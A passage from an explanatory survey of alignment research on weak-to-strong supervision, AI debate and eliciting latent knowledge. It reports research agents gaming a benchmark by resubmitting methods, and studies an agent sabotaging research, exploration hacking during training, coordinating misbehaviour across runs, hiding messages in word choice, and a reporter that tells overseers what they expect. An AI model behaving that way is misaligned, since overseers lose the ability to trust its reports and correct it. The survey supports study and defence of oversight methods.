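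This seems right for problems with good benchmarks. Two months of a specialist's time may now be better spent building a hidden test for deception than developing another method to reduce it. Chen and colleagues also point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too rare in weaker models to seem worth measuring, which leaves agents with no score to improve.

Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the part of the work left to humans is manageable. Before a company deploys a new system, someone has to estimate from all the research how likely the system is to be pursuing a hidden aim. That estimate depends on at least two judgements that no benchmark can score: how much a test result implies about behaviour in the world, and how to combine many results that may share a flaw.

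The second can go badly wrong even if every paper is sound by ordinary standards. Suppose that ten papers all indicate that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If the papers all depend on a single assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is one in ten. Agents built from the same model are likely to share assumptions, and they can produce more papers than anyone can read.

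Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents' errors to be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't, including some that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might choose a file name that reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. For now, people devise the measures, including PGR, and agents optimise them. If agents begin to devise the measures too, a flaw in a measure will affect all the work that relies on it.

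Chen and colleagues accept much of this. They chose their ten failures partly because benchmarks determine the outcome, and they say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. But Anthropic hopes that a weak-to-strong method that works across many subjects could train agents to judge fuzzier questions, such as whether a research project is worth doing. Against hopes of this kind, Bowkis and colleagues argue that one can't measure whether a skill has carried over to a task without a way to judge performance on it. Burns's procedure has the same gap because its third step requires correct answers. If nobody has them for a task, there is no ceiling and PGR can't be calculated.

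### The five questions for weak-to-strong supervision

The problem's parts are well defined: two models, a set of examples and three measures of accuracy. Anyone with the released code can apply the success test. Researchers can also get feedback quickly and safely, since each training run in Anthropic's experiment took less than two hours and used models too small to do much harm.

Specifying which methods were allowed took more work than anyone expected. Researchers understand without being told that the student is supposed to learn from the supervisor, but the agents' tricks showed that a method could raise the score without this. Chen and colleagues wrote such unstated rules down, for instance that no method may use test data or copy a stronger model, and assigned a second model to enforce them. They still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method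 in the hope of a luckier score. A problem that is well posed for researchers may need restating for a machine that searches harder and shares fewer of their assumptions.

The weak point of this problem is its link to the original worry. The link is reasonably good for tasks that people will eventually be able to check, but poor for those on which human judgement is consistently wrong. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that would strengthen it, using research tasks that specialists can judge and other people can't. This applies Cotra's sandwiching proposal to fuzzier tasks. For example, non-specialists could work with AI agents to decide whether a safety paper's conclusions follow from its experiments, and specialists who had not taken part could then mark their verdicts. The same design could compare different kinds of help, including debate between AI systems.

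## Debate between AI systems: splitting one worry into problems for several disciplines

Debate helps a weak judge by setting two capable AI systems against each other. One system answers a question, the other is rewarded for finding faults in the answer, and a person who could not have answered the question alone decides which is right. Debate's inventors hoped that training both systems to win would make them honest. One inventor later helped expose a serious flaw in the idea, and another helped repair part of it. The UK government's AI Security Institute has since used debate to divide the worry about supervising superhuman systems into questions for specialists, many of whom have never worked on alignment.

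### One path through an argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how hard they are to supervise. The easiest are those people can demonstrate themselves. Next are tasks people can't demonstrate but can judge, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. On harder tasks, people need help finding the flaws in an answer, and the criticisms they are given may also be flawed.

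"AI safety via debate" proposes a game in which two systems, Alice and Bob, each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A judge picks the one that said the most true and useful things, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on a single claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue before a judge about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only this last point. A full list of reasons about every destination would be far too long to read, but strong debaters choose the line of argument they expect to win, so the one line the judge sees is evidence about the lines they didn't pursue.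 Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play one game.

Another example from the paper, counting prime numbers, shows how much work debate can save the judge. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, but there are six.

| Alice's claim | How she divides it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
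| 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up, notices that 15 is 3 × 5, and rules against her. Sixteen numbers take four rounds, and a million would take only 20.

Irving and colleagues explained this power with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. Let the judge be a program H that runs in polynomial time, so that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer the questions in a class called P. If Alice may give it a piece of evidence x to check, it can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice wins a debate about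 question q when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes.

Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for every". If the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, debate covers the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns is one example. Irving and colleagues wanted to show that a judge's limits need not be the limits of the systems being supervised, though they did not expect real systems to solve all such problems.

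### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime example, Bob must know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. If the range runs to numbers with hundreds of digits, no computer can work that out.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe trials in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the team changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy was cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater whose answers can't depend on which part of the argument the debate went on to examine.

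The team found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both sides know there is a mistake but neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct one. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that an honest person might plausibly make, that would support the wrong answer, and that has about an even chance of being true. He argues for it and repeats the process until he is either defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that he can derive almost anything from them.

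A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater can claim both that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest opponent would have to factor the number to know which.

A judge might see through that trick. The physics arguments were harder to reject because honest arguments looked much the same. Two honest arguments ran to about 30 statements each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater. Random checks don't help much. If one step in a thousand is wrong, checking ten at random finds the mistake 1% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be used to verify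 an argument only if the argument is short enough to search or still holds when a few of its steps are wrong.

The trials showed that ordinary people can produce such arguments on ordinary questions, which the theory could not show. An alternative is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps a person can check, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

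### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim to examine next and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.

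Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, of which one is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob is wrong by only ten percentage points. If she divides that subclaim in the same way, his next error will probably be about one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of the errors she exposes, so obfuscation earns her little.

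Bob could also cheat by giving low probabilities to true claims. To catch this, the rules compare his estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its parts imply, and a human judge decides the last round. The available reward grows each round, so an honest Alice who loses a little early on wins back more than she lost when Bob contradicts himself or the judge.

For this to work, the theorem requires three things of an honest Alice's argument:

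- **Decomposition.** The problem divides repeatedly into smaller ones, down to questions that a person can judge.
- **Provability.** Alice can correctly answer every question that arises on the way.
- **Stability.** Small errors in the parts have only a limited effect on the whole. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number.

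Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it. If 66 of 99 studies do, 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is about 4. If only 50 do, a single mistake would overturn it, and ρ is 50. A mathematical proof is also unstable, because one false step invalidates it.

If an honest argument meets all three conditions, Alice is guaranteed a minimum average reward. If she lies, a suitable Bob can keep her average reward low, even when her argument is unstable and nobody can answer the questions it raises. Instability therefore makes the method less useful but not less safe, because true claims with unstable arguments fail along with false ones.

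The theorem shows that a suitable Bob of moderate size exists, but not that training can find him. The proof constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. The bound on Bob's size also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. The theorem was precise enough for Chen, Li and Xun to find the error, whereas nobody could have refuted the vague claim "debate makes systems honest" as clearly. They corrected the error and became co-authors on the version dated July 2026.

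### A safety argument with holes in it

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. A safety case sketch leaves gaps for evidence that nobody has yet. The alignment team at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposed writing such sketches for promising alignment methods, turning the gaps into well-defined problems in existing fields, and paying specialists in those fields to work on them.

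Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, considered an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper, after which the developers reset everything. They would have to defend four claims:

1. **Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.** The main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them. The sketch needs a way to rule this out, and none exists.
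2. **Playing well means answering correctly nearly all the time.** This requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, reliable human judges, and stability.
3. **The agent stays as accurate in use as it was in training.** The developers would keep debating its actions and retraining it while it works.
4. **The setting can tolerate the remaining mistakes.** Sabotage must take more bad actions than the agent's error rate allows.

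An agent with a 0.2% error rate takes two bad actions on average in a run of 1,000, which is reassuring if sabotage requires ten. But an agent that could choose when to misbehave might keep the same average by taking 20 bad actions in one run and none in the next nine. Buhl and colleagues therefore say that the argument works only if separate runs can't coordinate, which is why the developers reset the data centre.

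In engineering, a safety case usually accompanies a system throughout its life. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify a system after developing it. The objection is fair for safety cases used to approve systems, but less so for sketches written to decide what research to do.

### From a blank box to query complexity

Stability shows how the method can work. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues wrote that they did not know how to support the claim that small errors would leave the result of a debate unchanged, and left its evidence box empty. The theorem on prover-estimator debate gave the claim a definition. The researchers who corrected the theorem then noticed that stability matched fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from query complexity, the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how much of an input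 an algorithm has to look at.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, used the connection to design a simpler protocol. Alice divides her claim into subclaims. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to examine, which he can do at random. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the studies support her, when in fact most do not. Then at least a sixth of all the studies are ones she wrongly counts as support. If Bob picks at random from the studies she counts, he finds one of these with probability at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

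If the argument is three levels deep and ρ is 4 at each level, one debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching Alice, and 300 debates have a more than 99% chance. With 99 subclaims at each level, checking everything would take nearly a million judgements. Honesty is now the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question, not just on average over many questions.

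Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, a source of verdicts with no known structure. Researchers who want debate to handle less stable arguments therefore need to drop the black-box assumption.

The theorems establish what follows if research arguments are stable, but someone still has to find out whether they are. UK AISI expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable point, such as an early restatement of the question that, if wrong, invalidates everything after it. A psychologist or machine learning researcher could study this by introducing small errors into real arguments and counting how often the verdict changes.

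### Paying other fields to help

The institute's Alignment Project started in July 2025 with £15 million, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that £5.6 million from OpenAI and support from Microsoft and others raised the total to over £27 million. The first round made more than 60 awards of £50,000 to £1 million each. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

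The project covers more than debate. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that applicants can go straight to their own. The debate sketch alone raises questions for at least five fields:

| Field | Question |
|---|---|
| Complexity theory | Can people turn a fragile argument into one that survives small errors? |
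| Game theory | Which rules make honesty the best strategy for debaters with limited computing power? |
| Learning theory | When does training reach the strategies that the proofs assume? |
| Machine learning | Do obfuscated arguments appear when AI systems debate each other? |
| Cognitive science | On which claims are human judges consistently wrong? |

On the learning theory question, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues objected in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) that earlier theorists had mostly analysed debaters who already know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters have to learn this from verdicts and never see the correct answers. They found problems that opposed debaters can't learn at all but cooperating ones learn after a fixed number of mistakes. This is a difficulty for debate because opposition between the debaters is meant to produce honesty.

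They also found that in some debate problems a few wrong verdicts cause many times as many mistakes, whereas in ordinary learning of this kind a learner's long-run error rate can fall to the error rate of its feedback. Buhl and colleagues had expected random errors by judges to average out during training. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because the theorem allows errors to occur wherever they do the most harm, but a full safety case would have to explain why real errors are less harmful.

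Irving was the institute's chief scientist when the project began. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, which he co-founded partly because no large group was devoted to alignment theory.

### Levine's invitation to mathematicians

Levine also sorts alignment problems by field, but starts from the stages of building an AI system: define the desired behaviour, measure it, train the system, test it, and deploy it. When the system fails in use, the developers return to an earlier stage. His example is a tool for proving inequalities. The definition is at fault if the tool proves something weaker than the mathematician wanted, and the measurement is at fault if the tool scores well only because the benchmark is full of short, standard problems.

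Each section of his survey ends with at least one open problem, and a public repository called MAIS (Math for AI Safety) contains the details and accepts solutions and new problems. The first problem concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both would do better if both cooperated. FairBot is a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it seems that they should wait for each other forever. This follows from Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

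Real programs can't search through proofs of unlimited length. The open problem is therefore to find how many symbols the shortest proof of P might need if the proof of "if P is provable, then P" takes k symbols. The answer would help show how long a search two FairBots need to cooperate. A newcomer could begin by programming two simple agents and recording the shortest search that works.

This problem is much more precisely defined than most of those in the debate sketch, several of which UK AISI admitted were not yet concrete enough to work on. But its link to the original worry is weaker. Today's AI agents don't decide whether to cooperate by searching for proofs about each other's code, and Levine warns that agents able to read each other so well could also collude against people. The link is clearer in a safety case sketch, where each problem comes with a statement of which safety claim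 it would support.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), founded by researchers from cryptography and other fields, is trying to get both by developing definitions and mechanisms together. It treats an impossibility proof as a sign that a problem may need reformulating, much as Dwork did with privacy.

### Are the parts independent?

UK AISI says that most of its questions are modular: a researcher can understand and work on one without understanding the rest or waiting for progress on them. The stability result supports this, since proving it required no knowledge of data centres. But whether an answer is useful often depends on the other answers. A guarantee against exploration hacking, which supports the first claim, is much less valuable if the judges reward the wrong things, a problem that falls under the second claim. The third claim depends on the same judges, and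 the retraining it involves might make the agent more capable, so that sabotage takes fewer bad actions than the fourth claim assumes.

Repairing one part can also damage another. Prover-estimator debate deals with obfuscation but has no cross-examination, so Alice could again change a word's meaning from one subclaim to the next. Simon's architect faced the same difficulty with the parts of a house. Somebody has to recheck the whole sketch whenever one piece changes.

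Progress on most of the parts isn't enough either, because all four claims must be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%.

### If debate fails

The evidence that debate works in practice is mixed. It has helped judges mainly when the debaters could see information that the judges couldn't, such as the text a question was about. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls this information gap an artificial barrier. Buhl and colleagues report that the benefit had not carried over to experiments closer to the situation of a supervisor who has all the information but can't follow the reasoning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. A closely related method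 has had more success. Li and colleagues note that large-scale training in mathematical reasoning has used one model to criticise a proof and another to criticise the criticism.

A commenter on the UK AISI agenda did not expect debate to succeed but was glad that it led to problems worth solving anyway. This is true of only some of the problems. A way to detect exploration hacking would help with almost any method that trains models by reward, but a theorem about Bob's circuit size would be of little use without debate. A funder who doubts debate can therefore still support work on some of these problems.

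The commenter's deeper objection was that some vague notions are too broad to formalise directly. Researchers can formalise a notion that is narrower than the whole alignment problem, because they can take some background for granted. Systematic human error was the commenter's example of a notion that doesn't stay narrow, since with a detailed enough model of people, every error looks systematic. A full definition would have to say what people ought to have concluded on every question, which is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to find out. The commenter suggested studying how to build up such concepts gradually, or how to obtain them from other learned systems, instead of defining them first.

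The team replied that it did not need a full definition. It would assume only that people are wrong on some unknown small fraction of questions, and look for a protocol that checks whether errors on that fraction could reverse the answer. If they could, the protocol would report uncertainty. The team admitted that this is still a big assumption about people. The reply is a good answer to rare errors, wherever they occur, but it doesn't help with subjects that people usually get wrong, and it leaves open how anyone would establish the fraction.

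Researchers also disagree about whether the whole task is feasible. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a public debate from August 2026 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligence, said he expected aligning it to be beyond current human institutions. Irving strongly disagreed. A list of open problems can't settle this, because it shows which problems people have noticed, not how hard they are.

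### Debate and the five questions

The terms in the debate theorems have exact definitions, but the definition of "honesty" is weak. Buhl and colleagues define it as giving correct answers, so an honest mistake counts as dishonesty, and UK AISI lists a better definition among its open problems. Theoretical work succeeds if it produces a proof, and the correction of the stability theorem shows that other people check the proofs. Experimenters can measure how often judges reach the right verdict on questions with known answers.

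The assumptions behind debate are unusually explicit. Theorists can get feedback easily, but researchers who need human judges get it slowly. Most experiments have used the same collection of reading questions and shallow debates, so they are a poor test of long arguments.

The safety case links the research to the original worry, and because it is written down, others can challenge it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) challenges the step from honesty to safety by pointing out that honest debaters who follow the rules may still disclose information they shouldn't. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a larger limit, which is that their argument covers only settings where a few mistakes do little harm. They think the most dangerous systems will probably not be in such settings.

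## Eliciting latent knowledge: a problem sharpened by counterexamples

An AI system may know something that its overseers can't see, and never report it. Debate might help, because a rival system has a reason to reveal it. But Paul Christiano, one of debate's inventors, came to think that the most severe difficulties would remain even if debate worked as he hoped. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) restated the worry as a puzzle that an outsider could work on with pencil and paper. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's research organisation.

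### The vault

Their example is an AI system that operates the equipment in a vault to protect a diamond from robbers. The system's central part is a predictor, a neural network that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best.

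Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a robber swap the diamond for a fake, or cover the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. The video would look fine, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the fake or the screen. In this sense, it has latent knowledge of the theft.

Extra cameras would help only until the system found a plan that fooled all of them, so Christiano and colleagues instead add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Nobody can supply correct answers for the hard cases, so the obvious strategy is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in the hard ones.

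Two kinds of reporter would get a perfect score in this training. The direct translator finds whatever inside the predictor represents the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer.

| What happens | In the training data? | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
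| Nobody breaks in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a false picture | No | No | Yes |

If people mislabel even a few of the training videos, the simulator scores better than the translator, because it copies their mistakes. Burns and colleagues had a similar concern about strong models that learn to imitate their weak supervisors.

To define each reporter precisely, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram whose nodes stand for facts or quantities and whose arrows show which depend on which. The predictor's net might have a node for what is at each point in space, while a person's has a single node for where the diamond is. The translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the person's node to match. The simulator copies only the actions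 and the video into the person's net and infers everything else as the person would. Working out how one net corresponds to the other is called ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things a model of the world contains.

### Builder and breaker

ARC worked on the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker tells a story in which the strategy fails, including how the predictor works, how people label the data, and which bad reporter would score as well as the translator. The builder can ask for details and argue that the story is inconsistent or implausible. If the builder wins the argument, the breaker needs a new story; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

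One proposal was to let a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the videos. The operator knows things an observer would miss. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer will say the diamond is safe, which will be wrong according to the operator's label.

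The breaker answered with a better simulator that checks all 100 weaknesses. It gets the labels right because the operator's plan used only ideas a person could have. It fails later, when the vault's AI exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

The builder then added AI assistants, which teach the operator new science so that the labels can reflect it. Christiano and colleagues granted that the assistants would be honest and capable. The breaker replied that training a network may be a more efficient way to discover things than doing science. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain the folding to a person. ARC wanted a solution that needs only slightly more computation than the unsafe system. With so little extra computation, the assistants might never learn everything the predictor has learned,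 and a simulator of the best-taught human would pass the training and still miss some tampering.

After these exchanges, the builder moved from looking for better labels to looking for a way to favour the translator when no available label could separate it from the simulator. One idea was to penalise complexity, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the size of that model depends only on people, while the translator may have to grow with the predictor, so for a large enough predictor the penalty would favour the simulator. Penalising computing time looked more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some version of this penalty works.

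### Why one conceivable failure is enough

ARC gave up on a strategy after a single counterexample, even one about a predictor unlike any real network. This was mainly because a strategy that relies on people outwitting the AI could fail soon after AI systems overtake them, with little warning and no time to invent a replacement. Christiano and colleagues also thought they could reject many strategies on paper in the time it would take to program one. They accepted that real networks are messier than Bayes nets, but doubted that this would make honesty easier to train.

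This standard may reject methods that would work. For example, training on easy questions might produce the translator in every network that anyone builds. ARC's contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, conceded that the failures used to reject a method "may or may not come up in practice". Christiano and colleagues replied that the work would be useful even without a worst-case solution, because developers can learn from each counterexample what to watch for. They also expected a practical attempt to use many of the ideas they had rejected.

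That is a good reason to study worst cases, but it doesn't help a developer choose between two imperfect methods, because a counterexample doesn't show how likely it is. ARC's recent argument for its work does use a probability. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its executive director estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and presents ARC's approach as a backup for that case.

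### A contest with 197 entries

In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes for new strategies. A contestant wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest suited newcomers because they had to make only one move in a game, could model it on several earlier moves, and could ask naive questions about the rules. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people had sent in 30 proposals by mid-January, and that eight of them shared $70,000. *ELK prize results* gives a final count of 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

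None of the proposals solved the problem, but a proposal could win a prize by surviving every counterexample ARC had listed so far. The largest group of winners proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help, but so could a code hidden in the reporter's choice of words, and proposals open to this trick earned only a mention. Better versions allowed few possible answers to each question and required the answers to be consistent. ARC then imagined a reporter that hides its message in invented but consistent details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. ARC thought this counterexample required a substantial extra assumption about the world, so it gave these proposals prizes.

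Another winning proposal was to penalize sudden changes in answers between similar cases. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the robber puts up the false picture in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two camera frames. The translator's answers hardly change from one theft to the next. The simulator answers that the diamond is gone until the picture goes up unseen, then switches to answering that it is there. The penalty would single out the simulator unless the predictor stores its knowledge in something like sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the text but greatly changes what it describes, so the translator's answers would jump too.

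The contest produced some tricks and counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered. This suggests that the puzzle was clear, since so many strangers understood it the same way, and that the easy-to-find ideas were running out. Christiano had given a 25% chance of major progress within a year. ARC also admitted that its judging involved many fuzzy judgement calls and slightly inconsistent standards.

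### From knowledge to explanations

ARC then turned to a more mathematical question. When the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond, this is usually because the diamond is there. If researchers could formally explain why the predictor normally makes this prediction, they might notice when it makes the same prediction for a different reason, such as a screen. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It would work only if such explanations exist for the behaviour of networks.

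The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a general principle that supports this hope, which is that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* tries to make this principle exact for circuits, which are networks of simple operations on bits. A circuit is reversible if every gate in it is, so you can always recover the input from the output.

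Let C be a reversible circuit that turns strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. ARC's conjecture is that there is a verifier V, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and receives a circuit C and an advice string s, such that:

- for every C with property P, there is an s, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, s) = 1;
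- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such s.

For a random circuit, ARC suggests n² layers, each with n random gates that act on three bits apiece.

Property P would be an outrageous coincidence in such a circuit. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2^(−n) of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is roughly e^(−2^n). With n = 5, the expected number of such outputs is 32, and the chance of none is about one in 80 trillion. But a circuit that flips every bit obviously has property P, because it turns the zeros into ones. The advice string can describe structure of this kind.

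ARC discarded earlier versions that had counterexamples. In one, the coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. A verifier could handle this without any advice by trying a few random inputs. In the present version, sampling is impractical for large n. With n = 100, finding one output that breaks property P would take about 10³⁰ tries.

The 99% figure matters because at 100% the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP = coNP would mean that every true claim that a single, easily checked counterexample could have refuted also has a short proof. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, explains that at 99% the verifier only needs to spot some structure that *could* give the circuit property P, without establishing that it does.

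The conjecture still appears to be open as of December 2026. UK AISI listed it among its open theoretical problems in 2025. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that a weak form, together with an extra assumption, implies a stronger one, but this doesn't settle either form. The conjecture may be very hard to prove or refute. ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it even if it's true. A refutation that relied on no unproved assumption would show that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P and NP differ, which would settle the most famous open question in the field. Researchers may have to be content with a specific verifier that nobody manages to fool.

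### Predicting a network without sampling it

By late 2025, ARC had a more practical goal, which *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as understanding a network's outputs better than one can by running the network on random inputs. The paper's matching sampling principle is that a "mechanistic" estimator can always do at least as well as sampling.

ARC has no definition of "mechanistic", but its rule of thumb is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account, gives the example of estimating how many of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 600 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 60% for all the numbers. The mechanistic estimator starts from a presumption of 50% and corrects it only for the 1,000 numbers checked,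 which moves the estimate to about 50.00001%. Similarly, a model's good behaviour in 1,000 tests would not raise the estimate of how well it behaves elsewhere. This is attractive if the model may be behaving well only when someone is checking. But the estimator can be badly wrong when its presumption is wrong, and ARC's hope that an explanation would then exist to correct it rests on the no-coincidence principle.

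Hilton (2026) reports some success in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* with a method that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network without running it. The method is more accurate than sampling when the network is wide. The networks are untrained, with random weights. Hilton compares this result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

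ARC also hoped to replace the word "mechanistic" with a formal criterion. After t samples, the expected squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/t, so the sum of these errors grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that the sum of its errors stays finite. Researchers or AI systems could then have searched for estimators with a finite sum and hoped that those would be mechanistic.

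After about six months of work, just before ARC was due to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that they verified it in the proof-checking language Lean. It disproves one form of the conjecture and makes the main form very likely false, but it does not refute the matching sampling principle. The formal substitute was also flawed because methods that spread their sample points evenly often achieve a finite sum without being mechanistic, so a search could have found a method that wasn't mechanistic.

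Work on the conjecture had taken about a person-year, which Hilton and colleagues call a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the time. They think they should have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since shifted effort towards conceptual work, where people still have to decide which questions to ask.

### Models with planted secrets

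Experimenters have taken a more direct route by training models not to volunteer facts that the experimenters already know, such as the model that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues published. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes the most common approach to finding out what a model knows as some variation on asking it. Because the fact is known in advance, anyone can check whether that approach or an alternative recovers it.

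But finding a planted secret doesn't show whether a reporter is a translator or a simulator. To tell them apart, experimenters would have to train a reporter on labels from people who had been deceived. They could show the labelers an edited video of a room, keep the full recording, and ask the trained reporter about what they had cut. A reporter that repeats the labelers' mistakes is a simulator. Even a good result might not carry over to a real system. ARC raised this objection with contestants who wanted to train reporters in simulated worlds where the truth is known, since a reporter might translate honestly there but not in reality.

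### What each version gained and lost

| | The 2021 puzzle | No-coincidence conjecture | Matching sampling | Planted secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined objects | All but "knowledge" | Yes | All but "mechanistic" | Yes |
| Success test | Nobody can think of a counterexample | A proof or refutation, perhaps out of reach | Lower error than sampling at the same cost | The investigator finds the secret |
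| Stated assumptions | Yes: any predictor, little extra computation | Yes | Yes for random networks, not yet for real data | Yes, if the rules say what the investigator may see |
| Affordable feedback | Hours, on paper | Slow | Quick, and partly automatic | Quick and safe |
| Link to the worry | Strong | Indirect | Depends on reaching trained networks | Weak for knowledge that people lack the concepts for |

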